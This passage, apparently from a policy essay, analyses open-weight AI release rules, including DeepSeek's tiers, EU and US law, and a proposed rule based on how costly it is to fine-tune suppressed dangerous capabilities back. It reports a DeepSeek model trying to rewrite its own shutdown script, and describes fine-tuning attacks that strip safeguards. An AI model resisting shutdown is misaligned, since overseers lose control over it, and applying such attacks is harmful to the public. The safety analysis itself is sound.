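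OpenAI later relied on the same test for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a user-supplied policy. OpenAI reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had fine-tuned the new models from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. This is sensible for closely related models released soon afterwards, but would be less so years later, when attackers had cheaper hardware and better methods.

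### Is the model worse than what already exists?

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. If $R_{i-1}$ is the risk from all the models and tools available before release number $i$, and $R_i$ is the risk afterwards, the marginal risk is

$$\Delta_i = R_i - R_{i-1}.$$

Nobody can measure $R$ directly, so developers compare test scores. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss. The exception was a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, on which gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models both before and after the attack. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

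OpenAI compared an attacked version of gpt-oss with competitors' models that had not been attacked. Those models would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the comparison was more likely to exaggerate the added risk of releasing gpt-oss than to hide it. This makes OpenAI's conclusion more convincing. A developer that compared its own safeguarded model with an attacked competitor would be more likely to understate the added risk.

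Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, based its decision about Inkling on the same kind of comparison. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company released this model for text, images and audio on 15 July 2026, partly so that others could fine-tune it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment of Inkling and a smaller version. The company ran its own tests on dangerous subjects and general misuse, and commissioned a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage. NVIDIA's documentation for Inkling adds that the tests included versions with refusals suppressed.

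Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It didn't rely on test scores alone, and also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, its accessibility, or its ease of customisation could make a harmful capability easier to use. Ease of customisation is close to relearning cost, and it matters because two models with equal scores may need very different amounts of training to reach a dangerous level. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that ease of fine-tuning could matter in this way, but its comparison used only scores.

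In 2025, Meta similarly judged that publishing CWM, an open-weight coding model, was unlikely to meaningfully increase cybersecurity, chemical or biological risks beyond those already present. It put the model in the "moderate" category of its Frontier AI Framework.

### The case for marginal risk, and the ratchet

Developers who assess marginal risk do so because an attacker can switch to another open model. If an open model already scores 60% on a test of dangerous biology, withholding one that scores 58% would deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits, while an attacker could still use the first. A developer who considered only absolute risk might withhold the safer model and leave people using the more dangerous one.

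A developer can apply this reasoning correctly to every release and still end up somewhere it would never have agreed to go in one step. Adding up the marginal risks of $n$ releases gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i = R_n - R_0,$$

because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers treat any gain of less than three points as negligible. Ten releases that each improve on the last by two points would all pass, but together they would raise the best available score by 20 points.

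OpenAI's paper warns that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any one release standing out, and it recommends considering absolute risk as well. Imprecise tests make such a gradual increase harder to detect. Some of the paper's confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, so a real improvement of two points could easily look like no improvement.

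The estimated added risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. An open model that is no better than a closed one can still add risk, because nobody monitors its use. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model, since real attackers would have had to work around its protections.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a formal release policy based on comparisons with other models. The Chinese company considers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each risk. A model with ordinary overall scores can therefore face restrictions because it is unusually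 good at one dangerous task.

| Tier | Capability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

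A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report.

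DeepSeek approves open weights separately from its website and API, and tests candidates for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. Such protections can affect test results. ChinaTechNews reports that, in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

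But removing the filters around a model is a much weaker test than retraining it. News accounts of the policy describe tests without filters but mention no fine-tuning attack or attacker budget. That would leave a large gap in the testing if DeepSeek ever relied on suppression. Suppose a model reached L3 in biology and DeepSeek used unlearning to remove that knowledge. The model might then score low enough for L1, even though restoring the knowledge could take as few resources as it did for the unlearned models that Rosati and colleagues re-tested.

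One condition does relate to relearning cost. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that, for L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after release. In an open-weight model, such mitigations have to survive changes to the weights, and relearning cost is the natural way to measure how well they do. DeepSeek also filters its pretraining data, the suppression method with the highest measured relearning costs, but it does so for more general safety reasons.

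The policy also addresses the ratchet by having DeepSeek record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to each risk, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty. But a model can qualify for L1 just by being weaker than the best open model, so the baseline still rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger one. The L2 band may also be narrow, because the best open model in early December was about three months behind closed ones on the general index that Raschka used.

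According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. 程 calls measuring that margin an unsolved problem for the whole industry. The margin could mean a gap between the model's test score and a danger level, or a relearning cost far above what likely attackers can pay. These two measures could give different results for the same model.

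The committee that decides has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them. Still, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

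### Should testing be compulsory?

Anthropic wants governments to require tests of both open and closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out this position in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading US models at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet.

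Anthropic didn't sign. It says in its statement that it has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and it describes those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. It argues that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. Instead, it wants mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. It also supports controls on advanced chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

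The letter's signatories argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants testing to settle such questions, which is reasonable for a model's capabilities, but no test before release can show how quickly society can defend itself.

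Anthropic's proposal could include a test of relearning cost but does not specify one. Amodei mentions modular training, which resembles the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested, as a promising way to make open models safer. But he gives no attacker budget, recovery criterion or passing score. A developer could pass tests of only the published model by deleting a module that an attacker might retrain with little compute. If the tests covered the model after an attack, many results would depend on the attacker budget chosen.

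Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, also see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Requiring developers to simulate an expensive attack could have that effect, because OpenAI can afford to simulate an adversary with a seven-figure budget and many smaller developers can't. This is one reason the exemption in Anthropic's proposal matters.

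### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk. They then have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

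A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It comes closer than the other rules to addressing relearning cost, because it calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust to pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. An open-weight developer therefore can't rely on filters that run only on its own servers. But the code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand, and each developer writes its own framework and defines its own risk levels.

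Under METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based partly on the code, a developer compares its results with tiers of systemic risk and judges whether its mitigations are adequate for the measured level. In the August 2025 version, the developer doesn't have to apply the framework's security measures for unreleased weights if the model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. Securing such weights would achieve little, but the exemption also means that one developer's open release can lower the security required of another.

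The EU sets a compute cutoff for fine-tuning, though for a different purpose. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of their own. If they can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that legal threshold is $10^{25}$ operations.

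Measured relearning runs used far less compute than this threshold. A third of the largest protein model's pretraining compute is roughly 80 to 135 times the compute used to restore it. The attack on filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues would have to run about 600 times as long to reach the threshold. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, a third of the pretraining compute would cost about $11 million at the chip price and efficiency used for the protein study, so even the adversary with a million-dollar budget in OpenAI's test would remain well below the threshold.

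The one-third criterion determines who is legally responsible for a heavily modified model. It was not designed to catch attacks, most of which fall below it, and it would be a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous. METR's hypothetical biology start-up, for example, could restore a hazardous capability and publish the result without becoming a provider under the criterion.

### US law and export controls

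California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. All of these developers must publish a report when they release a new model above this threshold, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. California's act requires developers to explain their decisions, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing a model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

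The law's compute threshold may also miss capable models. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. An open model trained as efficiently could be highly capable and still fall outside the law.

US federal policy has generally favoured open weights. In a July 2024 report, the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights. Neither document set a technical test that a model must pass before its weights are released.

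The federal government has been more willing to restrict closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Next Web calls the licence requirement the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

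Anthropic objected to the order on grounds of marginal risk, arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that prompted it. Such an order could do little about weights that are already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

Any US rule would also have limited reach, since several of the strongest open models come from China. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that the Chinese government would eventually make its developers keep their models closed, but Webster noted in August that the open releases had continued (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

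## How would a release rule based on relearning cost work?

A release rule based on relearning cost would set an attacker budget and a time period. A developer could publish a model's weights only if restoring the suppressed capability would probably cost more than that budget throughout the period. Nobody seems to have published such a rule. Some proposals make release depend on how well a safeguard survives tampering, but they don't set a minimum amount of tampering it must survive.

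### How close do published proposals come?

The closest existing rule is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November. The framework sorts models into three zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model because its risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. For a yellow-zone model, the developer restricts or stages access, and for a red-zone model, it suspends the release.

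Tse and colleagues write that the risk remaining after an open release depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, and they consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary. But they don't specify a relearning cost, attacker budget or period, and they recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same writers, calls for clear thresholds for open release, but neither publication gives numbers.

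Current practice falls far short of any such standard. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices they recommend, and most met none.

### Four ways to set the threshold

A dollar threshold compares the relearning cost with what an assumed attacker can spend. A developer can game it by testing with a weak attack or choosing a recovery criterion that is hard to reach, since both raise the reported cost. The threshold also becomes outdated as fine-tuning gets cheaper and as people find it easier to share the cost. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, describe how research is making this sharing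 easier, so that, for example, ten people with $1,000 each can pay for a $10,000 attack.

A threshold set as a share of pretraining compute doesn't change with chip prices, but the same share can cost attackers far more for one model than for another. Restoring the largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues took 0.25% to 0.42% of its pretraining compute, or $47 to $79. The same share of a $100 million training run would cost $250,000 to $420,000. Neither model could be released under a 0.5% threshold, although far fewer attackers could afford to restore the second. Developers could also game the threshold by counting only part of their pretraining compute, which makes the share look larger.

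A ratio rule compares the relearning cost with the cost of the cheapest existing way to get the same capability. This reflects the choice an attacker faces. However, a model whose capability costs $50 to restore would pass if an equally capable alternative cost $40. The result can also change overnight, because a competitor's release can make the alternative cheaper, and a model that failed one day could then pass the next. Özcan and colleagues similarly complain that OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss relied on "a moving target". A developer could also game the ratio by choosing a cheap but less capable alternative for the comparison.

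The remaining option is to require the relearning cost to stay above the attacker budget for a set period, such as three years. This accounts for falling costs, but it depends on a forecast of how fast they will fall, and nobody has measured that rate for relearning. A developer could pass by assuming a slow rate, so the regulator or testing body would have to choose the rate.

A budget and a period together describe the protection the public is supposed to get. The ratio is more useful for exempting a release when an equally capable model without the suppression is already available. The share of pretraining compute shows how close the relearning cost is to the cost of training a new model, but adds little else.

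### A rule that allows for uncertainty

The rule below and its worked case are illustrative constructions, not anyone's published proposal. A developer may release the weights if

$$\Pr(\text{relearning cost falls below } B \text{ within } T \text{ years}) < p,$$

where $B$ is the attacker budget and $p$ is the largest acceptable chance of failure. Let $C_0$ be the median estimate of today's cost and $r$ the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ powers of ten, the chance of failure is

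$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_{10}(B\,r^T/C_0)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the median estimate of the relearning cost is $300,000, thousands of times the cost of restoring the protein model. The spread is half a power of ten, or a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the true cost is between $95,000 and $950,000. Suppose also that the attacker's budget is $10,000, the period is three years and the acceptable chance of failure is 5%.

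| Assumption | Chance of falling below $10,000 within three years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 1.4-fold a year | 2% | Pass |
| Cost falls 4.2-fold a year | 78% | Fail |
| Either rate, equally likely | 40% | Fail |
| 1.4-fold a year, but the spread is a full power of ten | 15% | Fail |

Whether a release passes depends on the yearly rate. The median estimate of relearning cost today has to be at least $182,000 at the slower rate and $4.9 million at the faster one. A developer who thinks either rate could be right would have to be about 96% sure of the slower one to pass.

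More uncertainty about the relearning cost makes the rule harder to satisfy, which gives developers a reason to pay for better measurements. With a spread of half a power of ten, the forecast's median must be 6.6 times what the rule would require if the cost were known exactly.

Even with a 5% limit per model, the risk that at least one model fails can be higher than 5%. If 20 models each had a 5% chance of failure and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one failed would be 64%. In practice the failures would be linked, because a cheaper way to fine-tune models would lower the relearning cost of all 20 at once. The regulator would therefore need to consider how many models rely on the same forecast.

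### Who tests the model, and against which attacker?

The rule needs testers who don't work for the developer. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that only gpt-oss reported any tampering tests. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

Outside testing so far has not always covered relearning. Thinking Machines Lab had outside organisations test Inkling but describes the fine-tuning study as its own work. To test relearning, independent testers would need the model's weights. For a filtered model, they would also need either a matching model trained without filtering or a fixed target score.

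They would also need data on the dangerous subject. A government institute could hold one collection and use it to test every developer's models, so that each company didn't have to assemble its own. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes should lead the work on risk thresholds and documented test methods, and holding the data would fit with that work.

The testers then need a standard attacker. Tse and colleagues describe four groups that could supply one:

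| Group | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing tools and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune with public tools on a single machine |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data and compute comparable to a developer's |

The budget should match the best-resourced group that might plausibly share a restored model, rather than the group most likely to cause harm. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove a safeguard themselves, because a more capable group can do it and publish the result.

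The choice of attacker budget can matter more than anything else in the rule. The model in the worked case has a good chance of withstanding an attacker with $10,000 to spend, but it would fail on the day of release against one with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

The standard must also say which expenses count. If the attacker's budget covers only compute, the relearning cost should too. If testers add $20,000 for data to the relearning cost, the budget has to include what an attacker could spend on data. The forecast then also has to allow for the possibility that someone publishes a suitable dataset.

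### A margin for attacks nobody has tried

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on open-weight safeguards, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because users can manipulate prompts or a model's internal activity with far fewer resources.

Even the cost of fine-tuning can be misleading. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues' study. They represented each model with different weights that gave the same answers, then ran the same attack on both versions.

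| Model | Score on the attacker's training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 69% | 60% |
| Filtered, original | 59% | 45% |
| Filtered, altered | 69% | 54% |
| Unfiltered, altered | 62% | 43% |

The alteration removed the filtered model's apparent advantage on the questions used in training and more than half of it on new questions. A different alteration made the unfiltered model look about as tamper-resistant as the filtered one, although the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge.

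Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for this effect. Their results are too limited to support this conclusion, because they ran each attack only three times, for 293 steps, on questions from a benchmark. Longer tests on other models have found larger differences between filtering and unlearning. But the experiment shows that testing one attack on one version of the weights isn't enough to certify a safeguard.

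The spread in the forecast doesn't fully account for attacks that testers missed. Ordinary measurement errors can go in either direction, but a missed attack can only make the true cost lower than the measured cost. The rule could correct for this by dividing the measured cost by a safety margin before calculating the chance of failure. In the worked case, a tenfold margin raises the chance of failure from 2% to 47% at the slower rate. The model could pass only with a margin below about 1.65.

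The tenfold margin is arbitrary. Testers could instead set it by recording how far new attacks reduce the measured cost of relearning capabilities suppressed by older safeguards. This record would also show whether researchers are running out of attacks that lower this cost or still finding them regularly.

### Access before release, and plans for afterwards

Staged access would let a developer check the forecast while still able to withdraw the model. Thinking Machines Lab describes a sequence that starts with a small group using the model through an API, widens to monitored public access and may end with open weights. In an intermediate stage, customers fine-tune the model on the company's computers, where the company can monitor what they do and close their accounts.

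Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then gave more people access, and published the weights once its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

During this period, independent testers would attack the actual model and compare the relearning cost with the predicted range. If the cost fell below that range, the release would stop. Watching ordinary customers would be less informative, because a serious attacker has good reason to wait for the weights instead of revealing a method to the company.

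A model that fails the release rule could still be available to approved researchers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues point to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to biomedical data under security rules. They also suggest sandboxes, where people can experiment with a model without access to its weights. Letting approved researchers download the weights preserves more of the benefits of openness than a sandbox does, but a single leak would make the weights public.

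After a developer publishes the weights, testers should repeat the attack every year. Suppose everyone expected the $300,000 cost in the worked case to fall 1.4-fold a year, but it fell 4.2-fold. After one year, the testers would find a cost of about $71,000 instead of $214,000. At that rate, the cost would reach $10,000 about 16 months after that test, so the yearly test would give some warning.

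Nobody could use that time to recall the model. Tse and colleagues say that if a model becomes unacceptable after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Hosting sites can remove restored versions and check who is downloading models. But people often re-upload modified copies without the original's use restrictions. Casper and colleagues also estimate that, with current methods, tracing how models are related across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

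These measures only slow the spread of a restored model, so the more important fallback is to warn the people who defend against its misuse. Before release, the developer and the testers should agree on which result triggers a warning and who receives it (for example, companies that make DNA to order). If the forecast fails, other developers should also stop relying on the same safeguard until testers have measured it again.

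### Could a developer pass without making the model safer?

If the threshold is published, developers may learn to pass the test without making the capability much harder to restore. In its developers' own tests, TAR was weaker against kinds of attack they hadn't used in training. A developer who knew which attacks the testers would use could deliberately train a model to resist only those.

Testers can make this harder by choosing the attacks after the developer has finalized the weights, and by keeping some attacks secret. They can also use Deeb and Roger's test, which checks whether retraining on some facts brings back others. A developer who fails a secret test can't easily check the result, but a second independent team could repeat the test if the developer appealed.

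Another objection is that benchmark scores may not reflect harm. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with tests that are easy to run and can rule out a higher risk, such as multiple-choice questions. If an attacked model still does badly on a sound multiple-choice test, further testing may be unnecessary. If it does well, testers should try realistic tasks, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it checked whether Inkling could apply dangerous knowledge.

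Better tests would narrow this gap but not close it. The 5% in the rule is the chance that relearning becomes affordable, which could be much higher or lower than the chance that someone causes harm.

### Would the developers who matter adopt it?

A rule in one country would miss many of the strongest open models, most of which are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The United States has not been moving towards such a rule. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government planned to leave these models out of its voluntary review of advanced AI.

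Chinese developers may be more willing than this objection assumes. Z.AI helped to write the framework that comes closest to the rule, and DeepSeek has adopted its own conditions for publishing weights. Governments could also offer legal protection in return. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, and a tested relearning cost could be one condition for such protection.

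The exemption for capabilities that are already available would apply as soon as anyone published an equally capable model without the suppression. The rule would then no longer restrict other developers or limit access to that capability. It would therefore matter most for the most capable open model.

### Would the rule amount to a ban?

At today's relearning costs, the rule would ban the release of any model whose release depends on suppression. No safeguard for which the cost of fully recovering the suppressed capability has been measured comes close to passing in the worked case, and the protein model would fail even against an attacker with $100.

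The rule would not stop the release of models that remain harmless after an attack. Even with its refusals removed, Inkling added little to what existing open models offered. A model like that needs no suppression, so its relearning cost doesn't matter.

The rule would be strict for more dangerous models because the safeguards are weak. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe tier of openness. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all.

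Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. The policy institute CEPA warns that early regulation could delay defenders' access to the models they need to secure their software. Casper and colleagues say that keeping some models closed might hold back open science or concentrate a lot of power. Approved access helps established researchers, but it does less for a small clinic that wants to run a model on its own patients' records.

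Small developers face a further burden if they have to pay for the tests. Many could afford the compute for repeated attacks on a small model, but a dangerous dataset and an unfiltered twin would cost much more. Public testing would reduce this burden. Tse and colleagues also recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, which would spare most small developers the full test. A small specialised biology model might still need it, since the model's general ability is a poor guide to what it can do with viruses.

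### What would the extra time be for?

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be useful if people use the delay to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a crucial complement to limiting what models can do.

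Defenders have some of this time even without a safeguard, because open models lag behind closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months. If developers suppressed a capability in every comparable open model and the safeguard lasted three years, defenders would have about three and a half years in total.

The useful length of time depends on the defence. A software company may be able to fix a known flaw in weeks, while getting DNA suppliers in many countries to screen their orders could take years. The rule can use a different period for each capability. Rearranging the formula gives the longest period for which a model passes with a 5% chance of failure:

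$$T_{\max} = \frac{\log_{10}(C_0/B) - 1.645\,\sigma}{\log_{10} r}.$$

For the $300,000 safeguard in the worked case, this is about 4.5 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one. At the faster rate, the model that failed the three-year test would pass a six-month test, with a 1% chance of failure. Six months might be enough to fix a known set of software flaws, but cyber skills are among the hardest to suppress without damaging useful skills.

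The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* argues that making safeguards harder to remove matters when removing them is currently trivial. This holds for people whom a small obstacle would stop, but a safeguard that costs $50 to undo does not delay an attacker with $10,000. Delay also achieves nothing if nobody builds the defence. A regulator could therefore ask which defence the period is meant for, who is building it and when it should be ready, and choose $T$ from the answers.
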